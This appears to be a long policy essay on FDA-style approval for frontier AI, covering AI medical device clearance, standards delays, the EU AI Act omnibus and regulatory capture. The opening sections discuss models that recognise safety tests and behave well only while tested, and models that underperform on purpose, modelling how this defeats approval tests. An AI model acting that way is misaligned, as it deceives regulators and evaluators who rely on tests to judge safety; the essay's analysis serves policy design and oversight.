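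Developers can look for signs of the problem by comparing how often a model says it is in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. If the rate is much higher in evaluations, the results may not carry over to ordinary use. The report acknowledges that a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such statements does not show that the results are sound.

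An agency could rely more safely on a test of dangerous capabilities to refuse approval than to grant it. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do it, but a model may also fail at a task it can do. The testers may have used the wrong prompts or tools, or the model may have performed below its ability, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers have observed in experiments.

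A test that models can recognise may be useless for approval. In the previous section's example, 80 of 100 products were safe, and approval required a 0.90 probability that a product was safe. Passing the test was enough to meet that threshold when 95% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones passed. Now suppose the products are AI models, and three-quarters of the unsafe ones recognise the test and behave well, while a fifth of the rest pass as before. Then 80% of unsafe models pass. The test passes 76 safe models and 16 unsafe ones, so the probability that a passing model is safe is 76/92, or about 0.83, which is below the threshold.

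The share of passing models that are safe is below the threshold for approval, so the regulator should refuse a model that passes. It should also refuse one that fails, since only half of failing models are safe. The test therefore cannot change the decision, and requiring it would only add paperwork to what is effectively a ban. A pass would be enough in this example only if no more than about 42% of unsafe models passed.

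More tests would help if each had an independent chance of catching an unsafe model. Five tests of this quality would raise the probability of safety to just over 0.90 for a model that passed them all, though about 23% of safe models would fail at least one. But a model that can detect one test may well detect the others, in which case the extra passes add very little evidence of safety. The agency would do better to seek other kinds of evidence, such as studies of a model's internal workings or records of a limited release.

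A regulator with weak tests could also allow a narrower use. Suppose restricting the model to vetted customers on the developer's own servers reduced the possible harm in the example from 90 to 35 and the benefit from 10 to 8. The threshold would fall to 35/43, or about 0.81, so the regulator could approve a model that passed the weak test. It could widen access as evidence from real use came in. It would not have this option for an open-weight model, because nobody can limit who uses the copies.

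## What the FDA's handling of AI medical devices shows

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. Most of them help doctors interpret scans, so they are much narrower than a frontier model, but they are the closest thing to a real test of FDA-style approval for AI. Very few of them went through anything like the phased trials that a new drug needs, so the procedure being tested is lighter than the phrase "FDA for AI" suggests.

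### Clearance by similarity

The usual route is the 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the company's data show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

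*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to 2023.

| Route | What the company has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | 668 |
| De Novo | A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device is safe and effective under suitable controls | 20 |
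| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective, usually with clinical evidence | 3 |

A De Novo device can become the predicate for later devices. In February 2018 the FDA authorised ContaCT, software from Viz.ai that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. The evidence included a retrospective study, in which the software analysed 300 scans that hospitals had already taken. Later that year the FDA cleared Aidoc's software for flagging suspected bleeding in the brain, with ContaCT as its predicate. The two products look for different conditions, but both bring urgent scans to a doctor's attention sooner.

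Retrospective tests suit this kind of product fairly well. Unlike a drug, which has to be tested on new patients, the software can be run on thousands of old scans, and researchers can compare its results with known diagnoses without putting any patient at risk.

A program can be accurate without helping patients. Suppose it catches 90% of strokes and correctly clears 90% of the other scans. If 50 of 1,000 scans show a stroke, the program flags 45 of them and 95 scans that show none, so about two-thirds of its alerts are false. Whether patients do better depends on how doctors respond to those alerts, which a test on stored scans cannot measure.

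Some companies do not test on patient data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 8.6% of these devices had a formal clinical trial and 68.6% had a retrospective analysis. The other 22.8% reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate. If the predicate also had little evidence behind it, successive devices can be cleared with little evidence.

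### The evidence behind 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, tried to measure this gap. Their study, in *PLOS Digital Health*, covers every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They ran automated searches for published studies of patient outcomes, collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries of 510(k) clearances, and looked for publications linked to those trials. Reviewers then extracted each trial's details by hand.

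Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of the study. Twelve of the 34 had posted results in the trial registry, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Three had trials whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure of health. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and nine trials had fewer than 100 participants. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

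These counts probably understate how much testing companies and researchers have done. The researchers who compiled them did not search systematically for unregistered studies, could not open every FDA summary, and had no access to companies' unpublished data. They list no trial held in a single country outside the United States, which appears to leave out MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. MASAI used Transpara, a product the FDA has cleared. However, the count of 34 trials may be too high in one respect, because the researchers' own table classes four of them as retrospective.

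Other counts are higher. Windecker and colleagues found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 AI devices at the time of clearance, RAPS reported in 2025. In an earlier study by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, 292 devices had validation data, and researchers had tested 148 of them prospectively, according to MedTech Dive. Only 22 of those tests were randomised controlled trials. Many AI devices have therefore had some clinical testing, but by any of these counts, strong evidence that they improve patients' health is rare.

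None of this shows that the devices are unsafe. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA has monitoring data the public cannot see, and that without a comparison group they cannot say whether AI devices have less evidence than other devices. There is little direct evidence on safety. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found that about 6% had been recalled, with nearly half of the recalls coming within a year of clearance. But a recall may concern a minor software fault, and a hospital may never notice that a program missed a tumour, so recall counts are a poor measure of how many patients were harmed.

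The FDA's veto has therefore not produced the extra testing that Carpenter and Ezell expect from approval regulation. A veto only makes companies run the tests that the regulator requires, and the FDA does not require an outcome trial for most AI devices. The FDA's record is thus a weak objection to their theory, but a stronger warning about how approval regimes can work in practice. Companies gain little by doing more than the minimum, because investors value clearance and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not anyone has shown a benefit.

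### Software that changes

A company can retrain an AI device on new data after clearance, but must normally submit a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* identified 69 AI products for detecting, diagnosing or prioritising disease in mid-2022. Companies had submitted improved versions of eight to the FDA.

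A predetermined change control plan lets a company avoid some of these repeat applications. The plan sets out the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. The FDA reviews it together with the device. The company can later make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the method and the new version passes the tests.

One of the first plans came with Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software guides medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists as they take images of the heart. The plan allowed the software's maker, Caption Health, to improve the algorithms later within agreed limits. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA accepted such plans several years before Congress authorised them in December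 2022.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI gives a hypothetical example of which software changes would require a new application. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels suggest a dangerous decline. The company's plan covers retraining to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the retrained version does this in the agreed tests, the company can install it without applying again. If the company finds that the software can also predict a decline before it begins, and wants to advertise this, it has to submit a new application, because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm.

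The plans work less well for devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other open-ended output. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that companies may struggle to specify changes to these devices in advance. A device's behaviour can change with a new prompt, a new source of documents or an update to the underlying model, which often belongs to another company.

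A frontier developer could still write a plan for routine updates, such as retraining a model to refuse a newly discovered type of harmful request, and specify a fixed set of tests for each new version. The plan could not cover a much larger training run, because nobody could list the model's new abilities beforehand.

### Approving the developer

The FDA also tried to review companies instead of products. In 2017, under Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, it started a software precertification pilot with nine companies, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Fitbit. The FDA would assess how well a company managed product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility and cybersecurity, and whether it looked for problems before they caused harm. A company that did well could release its lower-risk software without a review, or with a shorter one, and would share data on how the software performed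 in use.

US law requires the FDA to judge each device under the existing routes, so the agency could not replace that judgement with a favourable assessment of the manufacturer. Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, questioned the programme's legal basis in 2018. The FDA tested the idea only on De Novo applications, alongside its ordinary procedures. Few products qualified, and the agency could not require participants to provide the data it wanted. It closed the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that a system of this kind would need new legislation.

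The pilot ended without showing whether well-run companies make safer software. That question matters for frontier AI because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the developer licence that Altman proposed both depend on judging the organisation. The pilot does show that a regulator needs explicit power to approve companies and demand their data, and an international body could get those powers only from the treaty that creates it.

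### Generative AI devices

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper with no legal force and leaves open whether the agency would need new powers. Covington says formal policy could be months or years away.

Under the paper's approach, risk would depend on what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and on how bad the consequences of an error could be. As MedTech Dive explains, software that prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat by itself may carry a different risk from software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Covington notes that the FDA does not say how much evidence it would want at each risk level.

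The FDA's approach to testing borrows from how medical schools assess doctors. A company would first test the device against benchmarks of clinical skill, communication and safe behaviour, with pass marks set in advance. It would then confirm the results under realistic conditions, for example through shadow deployment, in which the software processes real cases but nobody acts on its answers.

Each device maker would have to evaluate its finished device, not just the foundation model, and prove that the device was safe and effective. A model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on the model's design, training data, known failures and update policy, and device makers could refer to that file in their applications. The file would not count as approval of the model. The FDA's approach is thus close to the AI Now Institute's view that applications are easier to approve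 than base models.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards were stronger. It has had difficulty getting drug companies to finish their post-approval studies, which is a reason for caution.

The FDA began testing a version of this trade in 2026 with TEMPO, a pilot for digital health devices in general, including some with generative AI. Under the terms in FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency agrees not to enforce certain rules, such as the need for authorisation before sale, while the company offers its device within a new Medicare payment scheme for chronic disease. The company collects patient data and reports to the FDA, and the agency expects it to apply for ordinary authorisation later. The pilot is open only to US-based manufacturers, so that the FDA can inspect them and see their records, and it excludes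 devices that could pose a serious risk. The agency plans to take up to about ten companies in each of four areas of care.

Four companies had joined the FDA's TEMPO pilot for digital health devices by 21 August 2026, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). One of them, Limbic, is developing an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for these uses. Still, it has more leverage over participants than over a drug company whose product is already approved, because participants still need authorisation to sell their devices for the same purpose outside the pilot.

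It's unclear whether the FDA has fully authorised any generative AI device. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not. But Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) found a 510(k) clearance from December 2025 for UpDoc, software that helps adults manage insulin. Its maker says it uses language models to talk with patients. One possible explanation is that UpDoc's conversational part only records information. A separate part carries out dosing instructions that a doctor has set, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM as a medical device*. This design keeps the conversational part, which is the least predictable, out of dosing decisions, where mistakes are most dangerous.

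### Staged authorisation and hospital models

Britain may make gradual release a formal route to market. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a commission in 2025 that published its proposals on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the central idea to the L-plates that learner drivers display. A new AI model would enter use under close supervision and tight restrictions, and would receive fuller authorisation if it performed safely.

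HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the first users could be healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. The commission also wants continuous monitoring and fines for manufacturers that break the law. It is concerned that many AI products now enter the British market as Class I devices, the lowest risk class, on the manufacturer's own declaration. The government has not yet responded.

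Staged authorisation gives a regulator evidence from real use while few people are exposed to the risk and the manufacturer is still seeking full authorisation. Its success depends on supervisors noticing errors, and a busy clinic may miss a plausible wrong answer more easily than a driving instructor would miss a learner's bad turn. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

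Teaching hospitals build AI models that they use on their own patients and never sell. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb, now at the American Enterprise Institute, wants Congress to write specific rules for these models, because neither commercial device regulation nor an absence of regulation suits them. A frontier laboratory's internal use of an unreleased model raises a similar problem, but a frontier model could harm people far outside the laboratory, whereas a hospital's model mainly endangers that hospital's patients.

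### General-purpose models

The FDA's authority over software depends largely on its intended use, and many AI products with medical effects fall outside it. Hospitals across the United States used a sepsis warning model from Epic, a health-records company, without FDA clearance. When outside researchers tested the model, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The case is better evidence of the FDA's limited reach than of weak clearance decisions, though Abulibdeh and colleagues cite it as a warning about untested AI.

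Commercial chatbots are a larger gap in FDA oversight. According to MedTech Dive, a researcher told an FDA advisory committee that nearly a quarter of people who use language models had used one for mental health, yet these chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit. If an AI regulator defined its remit by intended use, a developer could avoid regulation by not stating a specific use for its model. To cover dangerous capabilities, the regulator would have to assess what a model can do, regardless of its stated purpose.

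Clearance by similarity would also be risky for frontier models. Suppose a regulator accepted each new model if it was at most 5% more dangerous than the last. After 15 generations, the newest could be twice as dangerous as the first, even though no single increase looked large. US law guards against a version of this problem for devices with change control plans. When such a device is the predicate for a later one, the later device must be compared with the version the FDA originally authorised, before any planned changes. An AI regulator could likewise compare every model with a fixed limit.

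AI medical devices are easier to regulate than frontier models for three reasons. Most do one job, so a tester knows what counts as a correct answer. The users are mostly trained professionals who can overrule the software, though this is less true of new products for patients. And the main harms, such as a missed stroke or a wrong dose, are familiar. A frontier model has no fixed task, anyone can use it, including people who intend harm, and its worst effects may be new.

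The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. A regulator would have perhaps a few dozen frontier models to examine each year, so it could demand far more evidence about each one than the FDA requires for a program that reads medical scans.

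## Speed: standards and approvals against the pace of AI

Gathering more evidence takes time, and in 2026 developers have often surpassed the best available model within weeks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between February and June 2026, four models set successive records on it, at intervals of 28, 49 and 47 days. The pace is uneven, though, and the June record, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, still stood in the group's data from 1 September.

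ISO and the FDA work much more slowly than AI develops. An ISO standard can take 36 months to reach the approval stage, and the FDA aims to decide on a standard drug application in ten months. For the 510(k) clearance that most AI medical devices need, the FDA's target is 90 days, but that excludes time spent waiting for the company to answer questions, so clearance often takes four or five months.

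In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a quicker process in which developers would share their most capable models with a US standards body for review up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first.

### How far the frontier moves

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that rate, the best score should rise by about 14 × m/12 points during a procedure that takes m months.

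| Procedure or interval | Length | Movement at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| ISO standard, up to the approval stage | 36 months | 42 points |
| FDA review of a standard drug application | 10 months | 12 points |
| FDA clearance of a medical device | 90 days of agency time | 3.5 points |
| Average gap between records, February to June 2026 | 41 days | 1.6 points |
| Pre-release check | 30 days | 1 point |

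Claude Fable 5 scores 36 points higher than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A three-year standards project could therefore be planned around one generation of AI and finish when the newest models are further ahead of that generation than today's are of GPT-4. The 12 points gained during a drug review are about the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which came out ten months apart. The one point gained during a 30-day check is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from 159 to 166.

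The index measures general capability, not danger. A model can gain several points by improving at mathematics without becoming more hazardous, while a one-point gain could include the skill someone needs to make a pathogen. The trend may also change. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 points a year, so a committee that started work in August 2024 and relied on that rate would have expected 18 points of progress in three years, not 42.

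Delay matters less for a standard that sets general duties than for one that names particular benchmarks and pass marks, which would go out of date much faster. ISO/IEC 42001 came out nine months before the first reasoning models, but its duties to assess risks and keep records apply to them as well as to older models.

An approval regime delays the release of the product itself. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025. If it had instead submitted the model that day for a review on the FDA's timetable of about 12 months, the decision would be due in December 2026. At least four models have outperformed GPT-5.2 Pro since its release.

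If every developer had to wait ten months, and all of them kept training at the pace of early 2026, about seven record-setting models would be under review at any time. New approvals would still arrive about every six weeks. The public would always be about ten months behind, but progress would not have to slow unless developers needed the lost revenue to pay for training. Developers could meanwhile use the better models internally, which would widen the gap between them and everyone else.

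### Why the EU's AI standards came late

Slow work on standards has already delayed a law in the EU. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final AI Act. The two bodies missed a first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They had told Euronews (2025) in April 2025 that the work would run into 2026.

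The standards bodies said in a presentation published by the Council of the EU that work was delayed because the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined the committee had never drafted a standard. Smith, who writes about AI standards, adds that the bodies had limited resources and that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice to write down. Standards work can be slow in other fields too, and the revision of a European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade.

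CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two bodies' technical boards took in October 2025 to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the wider working groups would comment before each draft went to public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, the bodies would skip the usual final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the boards had also frozen proposals for unrelated AI standards.

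MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several of the people most involved opposed handing the drafts to selected experts. The law firm CMS reported that committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus. The committee members had a point, because broad agreement is the main reason for giving standards bodies this work.

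A month later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. Under its plan, the duties would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and by fixed dates at the latest. Legislators kept only the fixed dates. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU law that made the change, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected in part to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

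Parliament backed the law on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. It delayed the duties for uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

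CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the quality-management standard was approved in June 2026. The Commission gave it legal effect by citing it in October. On 21 October it was still the only harmonised standard for the act, according to the European Parliament. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists standards on logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity among the draft standards under development.

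DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft risk-management standard, gives 11 November as the end of the public enquiry. The quality-management standard took another four months to go from approval to citation, so the risk-management standard is unlikely to have legal effect before spring 2027. As of December 2026, companies that sell recruitment software have a year until their duties apply, and most of the standards they were supposed to follow are still missing.

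Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only give the EU more time. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a postponement does not fix. But the original timetable was also unrealistic. The Commission had allowed 23 months for the whole set of standards, and the first one alone took 37 months from request to approval, almost exactly ISO's limit. A regulator that makes its rules depend on standards should expect them to take at least three years, or decide beforehand what companies must do if the standards aren't ready.

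### What delay costs and what it buys

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, has said that the Trump administration was considering allowing the release of advanced AI models only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to that remark. It develops an argument its writers made in 2023 in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*.

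The essay's main example is beta blockers, a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays in approving these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that the FDA is too cautious because people blame it for approving harmful drugs but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for good ones.

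The essay expects delays to do more harm in AI than in medicine. Delaying a drug harms the patients who need it, but delaying a general-purpose model could hold back the whole economy, because people use it for many tasks, such as reading scans and finding software flaws. Large companies could survive the wait, but start-ups and university laboratories might not. The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that AI models often last.

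That last comparison is misleading. The 10 to 15 years run from a drug's discovery to its registration, and the FDA's review takes only about one of them. The agency does require the trials that fill much of the rest, but an AI regulator would choose its own tests, and computers can run thousands of them at once. The beta blocker history is a good argument against a ten-month review of every model but a much weaker one against a 30-day check, which would leave users about one point behind on the index. Delay also sometimes saves lives, as it did when the FDA held up thalidomide.

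Defenders of review reply that the wait produces information. The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that even the FDA's documentation requirements would be a "step-change" for AI, because developers currently account for so little. Advance notice also has practical uses. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a month's wait lets software companies use it to fix their products before attackers have access to it. The essay itself supports early access for cybersecurity defenders, which requires a delay between a model's completion and its general release.

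The wait might also build trust. CEPA, a policy institute, observes that corporate customers value an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because it shows that an outsider has examined the company. But this doesn't show that they would adopt AI fast enough to make up for a long delay.

Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that moderate rules early on would protect AI from a worse backlash later. It says nuclear technology began without regulatory limits, and that accidents such as Chernobyl then led to rules so strict that they held back a clean source of energy. This simplifies the history, since the United States had licensed civilian reactors since the 1950s, but the thalidomide disaster also led to stricter drug laws.

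These benefits depend on how good the tests are. If a model can detect a test and behave well until it ends, a month of testing still adds a month's delay but provides very little benefit.

### If only some developers wait

A rule that binds only some developers can let others overtake them. For a given date, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

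Other measures give different gaps:

- Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months.
- *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public but eight to ten where they are private. Developers can train for public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be closer to real ability.
- On another index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October against 58 for the best closed model, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported.

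If the United States made its closed developers wait ten months while Moonshot carried on as before, then by Raschka's measure an open-weight model would become the best available after about three months and stay ahead for the remaining seven. No regulator would have approved that model, and nobody could recall it. With a 30-day check, the closed models would stay ahead, but their lead would shrink from 93 days to 63.

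Waiting alone can also destroy the value of a test. In the earlier example of 100 products, safe products that passed contributed 7.6 of benefit on average and unsafe ones that passed did 3.6 of harm, for a net gain of 4. Now suppose a model is useful for 12 months before a rival's better one replaces it. Each month of testing then removes a twelfth of the benefit, while the possible harm stays the same. A one-month test yields 7.6 × 11/12 − 3.6, or about 3.4. A ten-month test yields 7.6 × 2/12 − 3.6, or about −2.3, which is worse than banning the model. The break-even point is just over six months. If every developer had to wait, the rival's model would be late too, and the first model would keep its full 12 months.

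Followers might slow down if the leaders did. They can train on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation, but only once they have access to the model. They also learn from a release what is possible. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* says that DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and argues that open models had not matched o1 eleven months after the breakthrough. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed ones keep making new tasks possible.

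This pattern would be likely whether followers depend on leaders or work independently with fewer chips. A release ban would not stop them from reading published research, hiring experienced staff or running their own experiments. The open-weight developers would still be behind after a ten-month wait only if they slowed to less than a third of their normal pace by Raschka's measure, or two-fifths by Epoch AI's. They seem likely to slow down somewhat, but not by that much.

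If a test of a leading closed model finds a dangerous ability, open-weight models may well have it a few months later. A regulator could use those months to warn hospitals, software companies or laboratories that make DNA to order.

### Faster procedures

Standards bodies can shorten their procedures, as ISO does with Technical Specifications and Publicly Available Specifications. But these shortcuts mostly save time on voting, and the EU's experience suggests that drafting takes longer than voting. The European boards dropped the final vote in October 2025, yet Germany could not open its public enquiry on the risk-management draft until September 2026. Deferring comments to the next edition saves more time, at the risk of publishing a text with known faults.

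Putting independent experts in charge of drafting may produce rules faster. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, drafted this way, took about ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025, while the first harmonised standard took 41 months from the Commission's request to its citation. The code carries no presumption of conformity, so its drafters had less at stake legally, but it gave developers something to follow when their duties began in August 2025. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

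Tests can go out of date even faster than the text of a standard. Hassabis wants the proposed US body to update its evaluations regularly, perhaps quarterly at first, and to replace those that have become too easy. At the current trend, the frontier would move about 3.5 points between quarterly updates. The body would eventually write private tests so that developers could not train for them. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* indirectly supports updating the tests, since it divides the recent history of AI into eras and uses different benchmarks for each.

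Frequent changes to tests make results hard to compare. Raschka had to use a separate long-term index because the better-known one changes its tests between versions. A regulator could run the old and new tests on the same models before switching, and keep the same limit on acceptable danger. Otherwise a developer could pass or fail because the test had become easier or harder, and nobody could tell whether the model had become more dangerous.

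Provisional approval would let a developer release a model to some users while testing continued. The FDA has had trouble getting companies to finish studies after approval, which suggests that the permission should expire automatically. It could lapse after 90 days unless the developer supplied the remaining evidence. The developer would then have a reason to hurry, and the regulator would not have to withdraw a product that people relied on. A change control plan could cover routine updates in the meantime. None of this would work for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall them.

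Lawmakers can also put a general duty in the law and the details in an annex that is easier to change. The law might forbid the release of a model that gives substantial help in making biological weapons, and the annex would list the tests and pass marks. The AI Act already works partly this way. The Commission can change the computing threshold for the most closely regulated general-purpose models through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. By contrast, the omnibus was an ordinary amendment and took eight months, even with a deadline approaching. The Commission could not use a delegated act to create a new duty to get approval, however, because EU law reserves the essential elements of a measure for legislators.

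International treaties can use annexes too. Under the main convention on safety at sea, most technical amendments take effect automatically unless more than a third of member states object, or the objecting states have at least half of the world's merchant shipping. Governments do not have to ratify each change, but amendments still cannot take effect until at least 18 months after adoption, long enough for the AI frontier to move 21 points. An AI treaty would need a much shorter period, which would give governments less time to object to rules that affect their own companies. Some might therefore refuse to join.

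## Who tests, who pays and who can stop a release

A fast review is of little use if the testers depend on the company whose model they are testing. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies discussed four ways to organise testing. A government agency could review models, as the FDA reviews drugs. The law could require audits by outside evaluators and let the government act on their findings. An industry-funded self-regulatory organisation, which makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision, could test its members' models. Or each company could choose and hire its own auditor.

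| Arrangement | Who tests | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency (the FDA, for drugs) | The company, with FDA reviewers checking its results | The company pays for trials, and industry fees cover much of the review | The FDA |
| Outside audits required by law | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer, a common fund or the government | A government agency, perhaps only through a court |
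| Self-regulatory organisation | The organisation, with government laboratories for security matters | Mostly the industry | Nobody at first, later the organisation |
| Auditors chosen by the companies | An auditor under contract to the company | The company | Only the company |

### How capture happens

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests over the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they can turn it to their advantage, for example by keeping out competitors. Capture can therefore make rules too strict as well as too lax. A large AI company might welcome an expensive test that its smaller rivals couldn't afford.

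An industry can capture its regulator without bribing anyone. The regulator may need the industry's money or information, its staff may hope for jobs there, and a company can pressure the politicians who control the regulator's budget. Capture is hard to prove because a decision that pleases a company may be correct. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore ask for evidence that the industry tried to shift a policy and that the public was worse off as a result.

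Depending on companies for information is an especially serious problem in AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, explain that outside testers see a new model only if the company agrees, and that they must sign a non-disclosure agreement and get access for one release at a time. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may not see the next model. Also, most people who know how to test frontier models work in the private sector.

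### What the FDA's fees have bought

The FDA has depended on the drug industry's money for more than thirty years. In 1992, after drug companies and people with AIDS complained about slow reviews, Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit an application with clinical data, plus annual fees for its approved drugs. These fees cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs and nearly half of its total budget. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its review deadlines with the industry.

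A company owes the application fee even if the FDA rejects its drug. A formula also fixes the total the fees should raise, so approving one more product doesn't bring the agency more money. The industry could more plausibly gain influence through the review deadlines. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and that these drugs were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data.

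Other evidence is more reassuring. Congress's audit office found in 2002 that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. That difference could easily be due to chance. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that were later withdrawn. The fees clearly sped up reviews and may have caused some hurried decisions, but none of these studies shows that companies get approvals in return for paying them.

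Personal contacts and careers may matter more than fees. In 2021 the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although none of its outside advisers had voted to accept the main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. A congressional investigation criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the company. Patient groups had also pressed for approval. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) found that 15 of 26 reviewers of cancer and blood-disease drugs who had left the FDA later worked or consulted for drug companies.

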